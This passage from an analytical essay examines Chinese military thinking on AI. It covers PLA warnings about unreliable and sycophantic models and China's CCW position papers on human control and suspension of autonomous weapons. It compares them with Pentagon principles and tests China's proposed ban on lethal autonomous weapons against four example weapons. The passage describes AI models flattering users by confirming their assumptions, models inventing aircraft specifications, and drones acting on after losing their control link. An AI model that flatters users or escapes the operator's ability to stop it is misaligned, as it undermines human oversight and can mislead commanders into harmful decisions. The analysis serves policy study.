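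Their worries overlap with those in Bresnick's sample but cover a wider range of risks. In 2019, specialists at the Academy of Military Sciences asked who would be responsible if a weapon destroyed civilian targets by mistake. They also warned that commercial AI could leak data about PLA personnel, and that a superintelligent machine might one day enslave humanity. According to a 2020 PLA Daily article, design flaws, program defects or operating errors could make a smart weapon temporarily "short-circuit". Designers, producers, managers, users and supervisors would all share the blame, which makes it hard to hold any of them responsible.

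Metcalf concludes that these discussions keep returning to the practical problem of how to control a system that is autonomous by definition. He thinks this is especially hard for the PLA because the Party demands absolute control over the army. He also says that current PLA doctrine does not accept an operator relinquishing a weapon to AI. But he cites no doctrinal text for this claim, and it is hard to reconcile with the 2019 proposal by three Academy of Military Sciences authors to let machines permit attacks in missile defence.

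According to Metcalf, a PLA researcher who thinks the PLA should worry about accountability will avoid saying so, because recommending policy is the Party's job. The researcher will instead summarize Western scholars who worry about it. Metcalf's example is a 2021 paper on autonomous weapons by scientists at the National University of Defense Technology. The PLA funded the research, and the paper cites only foreign work. It describes the difficulty of distinguishing targets by algorithm and the gap in responsibility when no person decides to kill, and concludes that the best current weapon combines a human with a machine. Metcalf advises readers to compare several such sources and notice which subjects the writers avoid.

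This method can make any literature review look like a coded warning. The scientists may have cited foreign work simply because foreigners had written most of what they needed. PLA researchers also study foreign AI to defeat it. According to Defense One (2025), the PLA treats an adversary's AI as a set of targets and assigns work on attacking each part. A Chinese paper on how decoys fool image classifiers could therefore be a warning about Chinese drones or advice on deceiving American ones.

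Details specific to China help distinguish the researchers' own concerns from those borrowed from Western scholars. The complaint about paper records at Dalian did not come from a Western scholar, and the lack of combat data is a problem for the PLA in a way that it is not for the Americans. The Chinese researchers Bresnick cites state both problems directly. The taboo that Metcalf describes therefore appears to apply much more to policy recommendations than to technical faults, so readers can take the technical complaints closer to face value.

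### Warnings in the military press

After Xi Jinping called in 2022 for faster development of unmanned combat forces, the Chinese navy's official newspaper, People's Navy, ran a series to explain intelligent warfare to naval personnel. The series included Zhang Long's *The "Cans" and "Cannots" of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence*, which the China Maritime Studies Institute at the U.S. Naval War College translated in 2024.

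Zhang Long warns against misjudging AI, whether by holding it in contempt or by believing it can do anything. He writes that AI can change the form of war, and he expects it to "completely change the human-centered control and decision-making model". It may also lower the threshold for starting wars and blur what counts as one. But he argues that war will remain political by nature and that AI cannot replace the soldiers and ordinary people who decide its outcome. His argument implies that leaders might wrongly expect machines to settle a conflict that depends on political aims and public support. His remedy is to keep military action subordinate to politics, whatever the technology can do.

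This would reduce the risk that a strategist is tempted into a war that looks easy, but not the risk that a ship's software mistakes a trawler for a frigate. It also allows considerable autonomy. The institute translated a second article from the same series, on the advantages of unmanned forces. According to the institute director's summary, the article says intelligent unmanned systems are more flexible because they eliminate the need for command and control.

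In June 2026, PLA Daily described a more specific failure, sycophancy, which is the tendency of AI models to agree with their users even when the users are wrong. Liu summarizes the article in a South China Morning Post report, *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*. PLA Daily attributed sycophancy to how developers train models and to feedback from people. Developers commonly have people rate a model's answers and then train it to earn higher ratings. Since people tend to like answers that agree with them, this training can reward agreement over accuracy.

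PLA Daily warned that generative AI can create an "information cocoon", in which the model distorts assessments and ignores alternatives to validate a choice that the user has already made. For example, an intelligence officer who believes that an American aircraft carrier is about to leave port might ask a model for signs of departure, while a colleague who thinks the ship is staying asks for signs of that. Each could get an equally confident list and mistake it for independent support. Because generative AI is entering command, intelligence assessment and war-gaming, the newspaper expected more tactical and strategic miscalculation, along with losses and collateral damage. Recorded Future, an American threat-intelligence company, judges in *Artificial Eyes* that the PLA has probably already bought generative AI for intelligence work.

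PLA Daily called for action against sycophancy in AI models. Jonathan Kwik, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, had analysed the problem a year earlier in *Digital Yes-Men* (2025). He proposed better model design and better training for users, according to the Asser Institute's summary, *Digital yes-men* (2025). A headquarters could also test for sycophancy fairly easily by asking a model the same question with opposite starting assumptions and checking whether its assessment changes.

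Sycophancy can weaken human approval as a safeguard. An alert officer may notice when a model misidentifies a ship, but has little reason to double-check an error that supports what the officer already favours. The PLA may be more exposed to this problem than most armed forces, since FPRI's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) describes a system in which subordinates already filter intelligence to suit their leaders. A sycophantic model would filter it further, and its output would look objective.

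Language models can also mislead officers with false information. Zhang Xianzhe, an engineer at the institute that designs China's J-20 stealth fighter, has warned that they give made-up figures for the payload, speed and combat radius of aircraft and get radar ranges wrong. MiGFlug, a company that sells flights in fighter jets, reported his warning in English in a blog post, *The J-36's Designers Have a Warning About AI*, so the wording deserves some caution. Zhang still considers the models good at mining large amounts of data.

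The United States has already had a scare of this kind, though it didn't involve an autonomous weapon. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describe a false report, prepared with the use of AI, that circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. It said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces began planning a response.

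### Whether the warnings reach tests, standards and training

Chinese specialists partly agree with their American critics about testing. Bresnick says his findings run contrary to some American accounts of Chinese views, and cites the 2021 NSCAI report. His findings do contradict any suggestion that Chinese specialists are indifferent to unreliable AI. But NSCAI mainly criticised China's procedures, and the specialists Bresnick studied criticise them too. They write that standards for intelligent weapons are at an early stage and that developers are building unmanned boats and submarines without robust ones. Tests are expensive and sometimes dangerous, and no programme could cover every situation a weapon might meet. The Pentagon faces that last problem just as much, but the complaints about missing standards are about China.

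The China Maritime Studies Institute's *Charging into Battle* (2024) profiles Wang Chengfei, a senior engineer at the Naval Research Academy who compiled a development guide and technical requirements for the navy's unmanned intelligent equipment. The profile credits Wang with filling many gaps in the specifications, so at least part of the navy has written requirements for these systems.

Whether those requirements bear on human control depends on what they specify. A limit on the share of civilian ships that a classifier may mistake for warships would bear on it, unlike a standard for battery connectors. Neither Wang's profile nor Bresnick's study gives such a limit for any Chinese weapon, though the PLA may have some in restricted documents. The American directive's testing requirements are at least public, which gives outsiders something to hold the Pentagon to.

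Training is better evidence that the worries have reached ordinary units. In August 2023, according to Defense One, a Chinese air force drone regiment added real and fake targets to its drills, so pilots had to tell them apart. Nobody has shown that the journal articles prompted the drills, but the pilots were practising against the kind of deception that the articles describe. In 2024, Chinese researchers proposed a way for underwater drones to recognize and ignore acoustic decoys. In April 2025, PLA Daily warned that commanders can gradually become dependent on technology.

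Other training treats AI mainly as a threat to secrecy. *Don't Let the "AI Helper" Become a Leak* (He Jialong and Chen Xin, 2026), an article in PLA Daily, describes a People's Armed Police unit in Guangxi, in southern China. A soldier there wanted a better fitness plan and was about to type the unit's training requirements and assessment rules into an AI app on his phone. His platoon leader stopped him because an outsider could piece together sensitive information from such questions. The unit now gives its members a card listing ten things to think about before using AI and ten things to check before entering text.

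The unit's leaders want soldiers to use AI without "losing control", by which they seem to mean losing control of information. He Jialong and Chen Xin don't discuss whether the app's advice might be wrong. In their story, the soldier follows it and his scores improve. A fitness app is very different from a missile battery, but the card shows that a PLA-run newspaper can report a concrete rule for using AI when the danger is leaks. By contrast, the newspaper's warning about sycophancy was a general call for action.

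### Usable or limited

These writers may want to make AI more usable, not limit it, and much of the PLA's recent writing supports this reading. Liu also reported that in April 2026, two months before the article on sycophancy, PLA Daily called the war with Iran a "turning point" for AI-driven warfare and urged the PLA to integrate AI faster. In July, Xi called for wider military use of unmanned systems and AI. *Chinese Military Confirms Leading Role of Artificial Intelligence in Future Wars* (Syzov, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes an article published that summer in *China Military Science*, in which Major General Zhu Xiaoqian wanted algorithms to produce optimal plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. In November, PLA Daily's *A Brief Analysis of How AI Empowers* (2026) called the study of AI's effects on combat a key to gaining the advantage.

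The sceptic is probably right about the motive, since the Chinese researchers Bresnick studied see AI as China's best chance of overtaking the United States, which most of them think is ahead. But an army also needs predictable weapons if they are to work. A drone that attacks Chinese ships or chases decoys is useless as well as dangerous, and tests that catch those faults are worth having whatever their purpose. American testing rules also serve military effectiveness.

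The motive for preventing failures matters more when a failure would do the PLA little harm. A commander who only wanted to win might accept a classifier that never mistakes a Chinese destroyer for an American one but sometimes mistakes a fishing boat for a patrol boat, even though it would not satisfy IHL. The researchers Bresnick cites do mention civilian deaths, but the remedies he reports mostly aim to improve performance.

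Usability and control also conflict when a drone loses its radio link. An engineer who puts the mission first will let the drone carry on, while one who puts control first will make it turn back or break off the mission. Better testing would not resolve this conflict, because a drone that carries on after losing contact may be working as designed.

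## The 2021 position paper and China's AI ethics rules

On 13 December 2021, China submitted a position paper on military AI, written by diplomats, to the CCW's review conference in Geneva. One clause asks states to try to ensure that people can suspend a weapon at any time, which gives engineers some official guidance on what a drone should do after losing its radio link. Xinhua (2021) reported that Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, called the paper China's first proposal to regulate military AI and the first of its kind under the CCW.

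The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper* on regulating military AI (2021) is fewer than a thousand words long in English. It makes eight groups of requests, covering subjects from strategic stability to technology trade, and addresses nearly all of them to "countries" in general. It doesn't describe the PLA's own procedures or set a date for changing them.

### What the clauses on control ask for

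The position paper's firmest wording is that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control". The English text uses "must" only three times, all in the paragraph on technological security, and elsewhere uses "need to" or "should". But the paper doesn't define "relevant" or "human control", and "human control" could mean approving each shot or only ordering the launch.

The next clause is clearer but imposes a weaker obligation: "efforts must be made to ensure human suspension at any time". Because it requires only efforts, a designer who fitted a reasonably reliable radio could comply even if a stop command didn't get through.

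Without the word "efforts", the clause would forbid many weapons, including ballistic missiles, which China is certainly not offering to give up. Either "relevant weapon systems" excludes such weapons, or "efforts" loosens the requirement enough to allow them. Nobody can suspend the drone that loses its link until contact returns, so the clause favours having it turn back or hold fire in the meantime, though it doesn't clearly require either.

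The paper also calls for "necessary human-machine interaction across the entire life cycle of weapons". A weapon's life cycle begins with design, so interaction by programmers and testers counts as well as interaction by operators. This is compatible with the view in *PLA Daily* that people can play their decisive role by writing the software and setting the goals. Under the paper's proposal, states decide what is necessary after considering the combat environment and the weapon's characteristics. A state could therefore argue for less interaction where jamming is heavy, which is also where an operator is most likely to lose control. The American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" is equally open to interpretation.

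In the position paper, China says countries should regard the human as "the final subject of responsibility", set up ways to hold people accountable, and train operators. CCW members had already agreed in 2019 that human responsibility for decisions to use weapons "must be retained", according to CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). China's clause doesn't specify which human is responsible, so it could be the designer, the operator or the general. The later, American-led *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* is a little more specific, because it places military AI within "a responsible human chain of command and control".

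The 2021 position paper is weakest on predictability. It says countries need to "keep improving" reliability but sets no minimum, so a classifier whose accuracy rose from 60% to 61% would comply. It also says they should regulate military AI in tiers and avoid "premature use" of technologies that may have serious consequences. Deciding what is premature requires testing standards, and Chinese engineers complain that theirs are immature.

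### The Chinese words for control

The news site Huanqiu published a Chinese summary of the paper as Li presented it to the conference. The summary uses *kekongxing*, the noun form of *kekong*, where the English text has "manageability". The word comes after security and reliability in a list. Since reliability already covers whether a weapon does what it should, *kekongxing* here probably refers more to the ability to stop or correct it.

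"Human control" translates a different expression, *renlei kongzhi*, which describes a relation between people and a weapon rather than a quality of the technology. The same sentence contains *guankong*, "management and control", meaning the capacity to supervise AI. The Chinese words for "manageability" and "management and control" are distinct, though English readers could easily take the translations for the same bureaucratic idea.

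Li wanted states to ensure that AI weapons "always" (*yongyuan*) remain under human control, which is stricter than the English clause, where "always" doesn't appear. But the Chinese summary doesn't have the English contrast between "need to" and "must". A single auxiliary, *yao*, governs the whole sentence, so improving controllability and ensuring human control carry the same force. The English contrast therefore deserves little weight. The summary also doesn't mention suspension.

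### Does the paper permit everything?

Two weeks after Li's presentation, The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) called the paper "gibberish" and objected that it never mentions restricting machines that choose and fire on targets autonomously. The headline is correct, because a drone that hunts for radars could satisfy every clause on control if an operator watched it and had a working stop button. But the article wrongly claims that the United States had no rules on such weapons either, when the Pentagon's directive was already nine years old.

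Some of these clauses do work as testable design requirements, although no one seems to have defended that view in print. Testers could fly a drone a hundred times, jam its radio on half the flights, send a stop command at random moments, and record how often and how quickly it stops. An auditor could check whether operators had completed their training and whether a named officer was responsible for each mission.

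The paper doesn't specify a passing score. If a drone stopped on 70 flights out of 100, one official could call that a failure and another could call it evidence of effort. Nobody can test "necessary" interaction or "premature" use until someone defines the terms. The American directive has no numerical threshold either, but it requires realistic tests and names the officials who must be satisfied. The clauses in China's paper mostly name topics for requirements that someone else would have to write.

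Still, the paper sets a minimal limit. A weapon deliberately designed with no means of stopping it would breach the suspension clause on any sensible reading, if it counts as a relevant weapon.

Meanwhile, PLA writers were giving different advice. In the same issue that covered Li's presentation, CNA's *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021) summarized an article about drones at sea from the PLA's English-language news site. The writers wanted drones to adjust their plans as the situation changed and "to act independently should they lose contact with other forces". This may mean finishing a patrol rather than choosing targets, but a person cannot suspend a drone at any time if it is acting independently because it has lost contact.

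The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, interprets the position paper in *Behind Beijing's proposal to regulate military applications of AI* as an attempt to look like a responsible international player. Megha Pardhi, an analyst quoted by The Next Web, suspected that Beijing feared falling behind. Ellis (2026), in the master's thesis *Silver Tongued*, notes that earlier scholars had found China promoting regulation abroad while developing autonomous weapons at home. The two are compatible, since a country can want rules for weapons it intends to build, and the United States also does both. A wish to look responsible would explain why China published the paper, but it is little evidence of whether the PLA follows it.

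### The civilian documents around it

The demand for suspension at any time probably came from civilian policy. In September 2021, an expert committee under China's science ministry issued the *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*. Under these norms, people should be able to halt an AI system whenever they choose, and AI should always stay under human control. The norms cover AI products and services in general, including online services, which can usually be switched off fairly easily. If the diplomats adapted this language three months later, that would help explain why it fits missiles so badly.

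The norms prescribe no penalties, but institutions can write them into their own rules. In 2026, a University of Science and Technology of China institute in Suzhou listed the norms among the foundations of its ethics committee's charter.

Chinese leaders strengthened AI ethics rules in March 2022. The *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2022) make AI a priority field alongside the life sciences and medicine. Offenders can lose funding, awards and professional qualifications, and Party members can also face Party discipline. The published text does not mention the military.

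In November 2022 Li submitted another position paper to the CCW, on the ethical governance of AI. It warned that misuse could undermine human dignity and equality, according to China Justice Observer's *China Submits Position Paper on Regulating AI's Military Applications* (2022). That article's headline confuses the ethics paper with the 2021 paper, but China Daily (2022) distinguishes between them. The ethics paper is mainly about AI in general, though a working paper from China (2025) lists both among the country's proposals for regulating military AI.

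Xi Jinping announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative* in October 2023. Its one sentence on the military asks all countries, "especially major powers", to take a prudent and responsible attitude to developing and using AI, but the initiative gives no criteria for judging what is prudent.

China returned to weapons in more detail in a submission to the UN, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025). In the Chinese text, humans remain ultimately responsible, and states must ensure that people control the relevant weapons. The passage on control doesn't repeat the most testable part of the 2021 paper, the demand that humans be able to suspend the weapons' operation at any time. The demand may have been left out for length, because the submission summarizes the 2021 paper approvingly and doesn't withdraw any of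 it. The submission also asks that measures to reduce risk not hinder innovation.

The emphasis changed again in China's latest general statement. In June 2026 Li's successor, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting that military AI had become an irreversible trend and spoke of using it responsibly, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026).

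China's domestic regulation has gone further than its diplomacy. Measures from September 2023 created a detailed procedure for reviewing research ethics. In April 2026 the industry ministry and nine other agencies issued separate trial measures for AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026). An earlier draft, translated by CSET as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, required companies, universities and other developers to have a committee check that their technology does not endanger lives or undermine the Party-led social order.

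| Document | Issuer | Covers the military? | Can anyone enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ethical norms, September 2021 | Expert committee under the science ministry | Not explicitly | Only through institutions that adopt them |
| Position paper on military AI, December 2021 | China's delegation to the CCW | Yes | No |
| Opinions on science ethics, March 2022 | General offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council | Not in the published text | Yes, through funding, employment and Party discipline |
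| Position paper on AI ethics, November 2022 | China's delegation to the CCW | Indirectly | No |
| Ethics review measures, September 2023 | Nine civilian bodies and one military body | Unclear | Yes for civilians; they name no military supervisor |
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Chinese government | In one sentence | No |
| Submission to the UN, April 2025 | Chinese government | Yes | No |
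| AI ethics review measures, April 2026 | Industry ministry and nine other agencies | No clear sign of it | Probably, for civilian developers |

With the possible exception of the 2023 measures, none of the documents both discusses weapons in any detail and provides for enforcement.

### Ethics review inside the PLA

The PLA's spokesmen have adopted the diplomats' language. Senior Colonel Wu Qian, the defence ministry's spokesman, cited both position papers in November 2023 and said that relevant weapons should always remain under human control, according to the PLA's news site. In March 2026 his colleague Jiang Bin said that all relevant weapons must be under human control to avoid "technological runaway", according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). Jiang was answering a question about the Pentagon's demand that American companies allow unrestricted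 military use of their AI, which gave him an easy opportunity to present China as careful. These statements at least commit the military's spokesmen as well as the Foreign Ministry, but they don't show what a drone regiment is required to do.

A year after Metcalf found no public PLA policy on AI ethics, a military body co-issued rules on ethics review. One of the ten issuers of the *Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial)* (2023) is the Science and Technology Commission of the Central Military Commission, which guides defence research. The measures took effect on 1 December 2023.

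An institution doing AI research in ethically sensitive areas must set up a committee of at least seven people, some of them outsiders. Researchers assess a project's risks and apply to the committee for approval. The committee checks, among other things, that algorithms and systems are reliable and *kekong*. Decisions need a two-thirds majority of the members present. The committee can later suspend or end the project.

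Projects on a special list also need a second review by at least five outside experts and follow-up checks at least every six months. The seventh item on the list is the development of highly autonomous decision systems for settings that pose risks to safety or health. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* describes these as systems "that could endanger human life", which is a fairly good description of a drone that picks its own targets.

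The rest of the text makes it doubtful that anyone would apply the item to such a drone. The measures assign supervision to provincial authorities and departments of the State Council, China's civilian government, which do not command the PLA. They require committees to register approved projects from the list on a national platform, where a secret weapon is unlikely to appear. Their only provision for work involving national security or state secrets is that it should follow the relevant laws and rules. The measures could plausibly apply to a university laboratory with a defence contract. The military body's signature suggests support for the idea of ethics review, but the text doesn't establish who would review a PLA institute's weapons or punish the institute for skipping the review.

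If the measures did apply to weapons, one article would be stricter than American policy. Committees can complete an urgent review within 72 hours, but nobody may use an emergency to avoid review or lower its standards, so the measures have no equivalent of the Pentagon's waiver. The comparison is imperfect because the Chinese committees review only research and development, not the decision to field a weapon.

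Ethics review may also be weaker in practice than on paper. Zhao Jingwu (2025), a law professor at Beihang University in Beijing, writes that Chinese ethics reviews of science and technology are often an empty formality and that the rules are vague about the reviews' scope, standards and procedures. He is describing the general system, where at least some of the rules and reviewers are public.

Chinese writers call the wider subject *junshi keji lunli*, military science and technology ethics. The PLA has medical ethics boards at its hospitals, but it does not seem to have publicly named a committee that reviews weapons on ethical grounds. An unannounced one may exist, and the Science and Technology Commission would be an obvious body to run it. The commission's signature on the 2023 measures is the best public evidence that anyone in the PLA has formal responsibilities in this area.

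### The Pentagon's principles

The American counterpart to these papers also began as advice. In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, proposed ethical principles for the Pentagon's use of AI in and out of combat. HSToday noted that they weren't legally binding and that the Pentagon could decide whether to adopt them. In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five principles, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

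The American principle closest to China's suspension clause is "governable", which requires the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. The Chinese clause is broader because it would also let a person suspend a weapon that was working perfectly, for example after a ceasefire. The American wording is firmer because the department says it will design systems with this ability, not just make efforts to. The "reliable" principle is also more specific than China's request to keep improving, as it calls for testing within well-defined uses across a system's life cycle.

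The larger difference is that the American principles apply specifically to the Pentagon, while in its paper China asks all countries to do certain things, and readers have to infer that it includes itself. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 also requires the AI in autonomous weapons to be consistent with the American principles. But Pentagon officials judge whether a weapon is governable enough, and they could rewrite the principles or drop them from the directive's next version.

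## Which autonomous weapons China has proposed to ban

Unlike the United States and Russia, China has told other governments that it supports a binding treaty against some autonomous weapons. This is some evidence that Beijing cares about human control, unless the ban would cover only weapons that nobody would build. China described those weapons much more narrowly in 2018 than in 2016.

### From a broad objection to five characteristics

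China submitted its first position paper on the subject, *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review*, in December 2016. Its diplomats doubted that LAWS could tell soldiers from civilians. They wrote that such weapons could not make proportionate decisions and that it would be difficult to hold anyone accountable for using them. They also expected LAWS to make wars cheaper and therefore more frequent. The one advantage they mentioned was that the weapons could take on very dangerous missions, such as those involving nuclear, biological or chemical threats.

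China therefore backed a legally binding protocol on the use of LAWS, similar to the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. That protocol forbids states to use or transfer lasers designed to blind people permanently. It doesn't forbid developing them, and it doesn't cover rangefinders or most other military lasers. A similar treaty on LAWS would restrict their use more than their development. Until states found a solution, China asked only for caution in using LAWS, not for a moratorium.

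Two of China's complaints in 2016 apply to its own later proposals. China called "human judgement" and "meaningful human control" vague concepts that could not replace a strict definition of the human role. It also argued that national legal reviews of new weapons could not solve the problem, because they vary from state to state and their findings are not binding. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) called for "necessary human-machine interaction", which is just as vague, and left each country to choose its own measures for regulating most autonomous weapons.

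China rejected the phrase "meaningful human control" as vague in 2016, and in its 2022 paper it wrote only of weapons that are "always under human control". The omission matters because other states use "meaningful" to rule out an operator who presses a button without understanding what the machine is about to do. It also complicates a recent account by Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, who writes in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) that China has held to a clear line that LAWS must stay under meaningful human control.

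In 2016 China objected to lethal autonomous weapons systems without defining them. In November 2017 it said states should prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot meet the requirements of international humanitarian law, according to Reaching Critical Will, a group that reports on UN disarmament meetings. A weapon that failed any one requirement would be prohibited, so one that could not tell a soldier from a farmer would be illegal even if its operator could always stop it.

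The position paper that China submitted in April 2018 took a different approach. As Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023), in *Prospects for the Global Governance of Autonomous Weapons*, quote it, China listed five characteristics of LAWS:

1. *Lethality*: a "sufficient payload (charge)" and lethal means.
2. *Autonomy*: "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process of executing a task".
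3. *Impossibility of termination*: "once started there is no way to terminate the device".
4. *Indiscriminate effects*: the device will kill and maim "regardless of conditions, scenarios, and targets".
5. *Evolution*: the device learns by itself from its surroundings and acquires new functions and abilities "in a way exceeding human expectations".

In 2016 China's diplomats objected to LAWS partly because the weapons would kill indiscriminately. In 2018 they made indiscriminate killing part of the definition, so a weapon that could classify targets reasonably well no longer counted as a LAWS. International humanitarian law already forbids weapons that their users cannot direct at a military target. Using a weapon with all five characteristics would therefore be illegal even without a new treaty.

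The autonomy clause is also narrower than it looks. A task presumably begins after someone has assigned it, since otherwise no weapon could qualify. But the words "entire process" suggest that a single human intervention during the task would take the weapon out of the category. A drone that received one course correction from its operator in the first ten minutes of a six-hour flight would arguably not be autonomous under China's definition, even if it later chose its own target.

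### Banning use but not development

The April 2018 paper did not repeat China's support for a binding protocol. According to Kania, it mentioned only the need for "full consideration" of how general legal norms apply to these weapons, and it warned against any prejudged outcome that might impede AI development. Yet a few days later, on 13 April, the Chinese delegation in Geneva announced that it wanted to negotiate a new CCW protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons.

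The announcement came at the end of a GGE meeting that 84 countries attended. *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018), by the coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of groups that want a ban, records that the campaign asked the Chinese delegation what it meant. The delegation replied that it supported banning the weapons' use, but not their development or production. The campaign then added China, with an asterisk, to its list of countries calling for a ban, which reached 26 that week.

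The campaign and the Chinese delegation both asked for a ban on "fully autonomous" weapons, but they defined the term differently, so their bans would have covered very different weapons. The asterisk reflected only part of this disagreement. The campaign considers a weapon fully autonomous if it identifies, selects and attacks targets without meaningful human control. A drone that hunts for radars on its own would meet that definition. It would not meet China's list of characteristics if it attacked only radars or if its operator could call it off.

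On the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest to evaluate progress in fully autonomous drone swarms and explore new ideas for fighting with intelligent swarms. Kania took the timing as a sign that China's diplomatic commitment was unlikely to stop it from building such weapons. That is probably right, but the two announcements are consistent, because a contest is part of development, which China had just told campaigners it wanted to keep legal.

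A ban on use alone is weak because countries can still legally build and store the weapon, then use it on the first day of a war. Rivals who know about the stockpile also have a reason to build their own. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical weapons but not their production, and several countries kept large stocks for decades. But a ban on developing autonomous weapons would be extremely hard to check, because much of the work is on software that also has civilian uses.

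It's also hard to know how seriously China meant the offer. At that meeting, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all rejected negotiating new law, and the CCW decides by consensus, so China could propose a treaty with little risk of having to sign one. Kania suggested that China might be trying to put pressure on the United States and other democracies, where public opinion about "killer robots" matters more.

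### The two tiers of 2022

In July 2022 China proposed that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. It described the unacceptable weapons with the same five characteristics, almost word for word, that it had used in 2018 to define LAWS. Under the 2018 definition, a weapon that lacked any one of them would have fallen outside the subject of the talks. The 2022 proposal is somewhat stricter because it at least envisages rules for such weapons. China also said that its classification should not hamper further discussion of what counts as a LAWS.

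China also no longer spoke only of banning use. It suggested "a legal instrument to prohibit such weapons systems" and asked countries to show more self-restraint in research and development. But it again cited the blinding-laser protocol as the example to follow, so it hadn't clearly accepted a ban on development. Bode and colleagues write that China had already supported an agreement not to develop fully autonomous weapons that people cannot suspend, citing the 2021 position paper. Their claim goes beyond the position paper, which asks states only to make efforts to ensure that people can suspend a weapon.

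Most analysts think a weapon must have all five characteristics before China would ban it. The main evidence comes from the 2022 paper, where China describes weapons "with all of the five characteristics" as clearly "anti-human" and suggests a treaty to prohibit "such weapons systems". The word "such" can only refer to weapons with all five. According to the Lieber Institute article, China kept this requirement in its contributions to the GGE through 2025.

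China complicates this reading just before the list by writing that the basic characteristics of unacceptable weapons should "include but not limited to the following". This leaves room for more characteristics, but adding one would widen the ban only if a single characteristic, or some smaller group of them, were enough to make a weapon unacceptable. If a weapon needed every characteristic on the list, an addition would narrow the ban. For example, if states added a sixth characteristic, such as the ability to operate for more than a week, fewer weapons would have all six.

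The sentence about "all of the five" favours the cumulative reading. But China says only that weapons with all five characteristics deserve a ban, not that weapons with four must stay legal. Nothing in the Chinese text rules out a proposal from another country to drop evolution from the list. It would be unwise to read much more into "including but not limited to", because drafters often add that phrase without much thought and the July version of the paper (China 2022) is headed "Unofficial Translation".

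China's limits on the scope of the talks are also inconsistent. It wants the talks to focus on platforms that carry a lethal payload, and argues that autonomy raises no humanitarian concern outside the "killing chain", for example in reconnaissance drones. Two paragraphs later it says the killing chain includes observation, orientation, decision and action. A drone that finds a column of trucks and sends their position to a missile battery performs the observation step. If it mistakes a refugee convoy for a military one, the people in the convoy may die even though the drone is unarmed.

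### Testing four weapons

The acceptable tier has conditions of its own. Weapons in it may be highly autonomous, but they must always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. They must be secure, credible, reliable and manageable, and comply with the IHL principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution. These conditions are demanding enough that many weapons outside the ban would fail them, as four simplified examples show:

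- an anti-personnel mine that explodes when someone steps on it;
- a missile-defence battery that fires automatically while an operator watches and can stop it;
- a loitering munition, which is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it, and which in this case keeps hunting for radars after jamming cuts its radio link;
- a swarm of drones that attacks military vehicles, changes its own tactics as it learns, and has no stop command.

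| Test | Mine | Missile-defence battery | Loitering munition after jamming | Self-learning swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human control during the whole task | Yes | No | Arguable, since an operator controlled the first part of the flight | Yes |
| Impossible to terminate | Yes, short of digging it up | No | Only while the link is down | Yes |
| Indiscriminate killing | Yes | No | No | No |
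| Evolution beyond human expectations | No | No | No | Yes |
| Can people suspend it at any time? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Tier | Neither | Acceptable, if it complies with IHL | Neither | Neither |

The mine has four of the five characteristics, and only its inability to learn keeps it out of the proposed ban. China would probably object that a mine is an "automatic" weapon, not an autonomous one. It asked the GGE to keep those categories apart, and the CCW already has a separate protocol on mines. But without the evolution requirement, a device with no computer in it would come close to meeting China's definition of an unacceptable autonomous weapon.

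Of the four, only the battery could fit the acceptable tier, depending on what "suspend" covers. The operator can stop it from firing again but may not be able to call back an interceptor already in the air. If China meant that people must be able to stop every munition until it hits, many ordinary guided missiles would fall outside the tier too.

The loitering munition is the most realistic of the difficult cases. According to Bode and colleagues, Chinese models such as the CH-901 and WS-43 can reportedly fly autonomously and identify and locate targets, but this doesn't show what they do after losing contact. The munition in the example had a working stop command when it took off, so it doesn't fit the description of a weapon that nobody can terminate "once started". It also can't be suspended "at any time", because nobody can stop it while the jamming lasts.

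The swarm would worry most people more than the other three weapons, because it learns, nobody supervises it and nobody can stop it. But China's proposal would not clearly ban it. The ban covers only weapons that attack regardless of target, and the swarm attacks only what it takes to be military vehicles. Adding a stop command might move the swarm towards the acceptable tier, although its makers would struggle to call it "reliable" if its behaviour could develop beyond what they expected.

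If every weapon is lethal and each of the other four characteristics is either present or absent, there are sixteen possible combinations. China proposes to ban one of them. At most two are acceptable, because an acceptable weapon must be under human control, possible to stop and able to discriminate, so only evolution can vary. At least thirteen fit neither definition, although China writes as if the two definitions covered every autonomous weapon. This is not an estimate of how many weapons would escape the ban, because real weapons are not spread evenly across the combinations.

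Negotiators could close this gap by treating every weapon that fails the acceptable tier's conditions as unacceptable, which would ban the swarm and the loitering munition and make China's proposal quite strict. Or they could regulate every weapon outside the ban, in which case a human's ability to suspend the weapon at any time would be a standard for national rules rather than a condition of legality.

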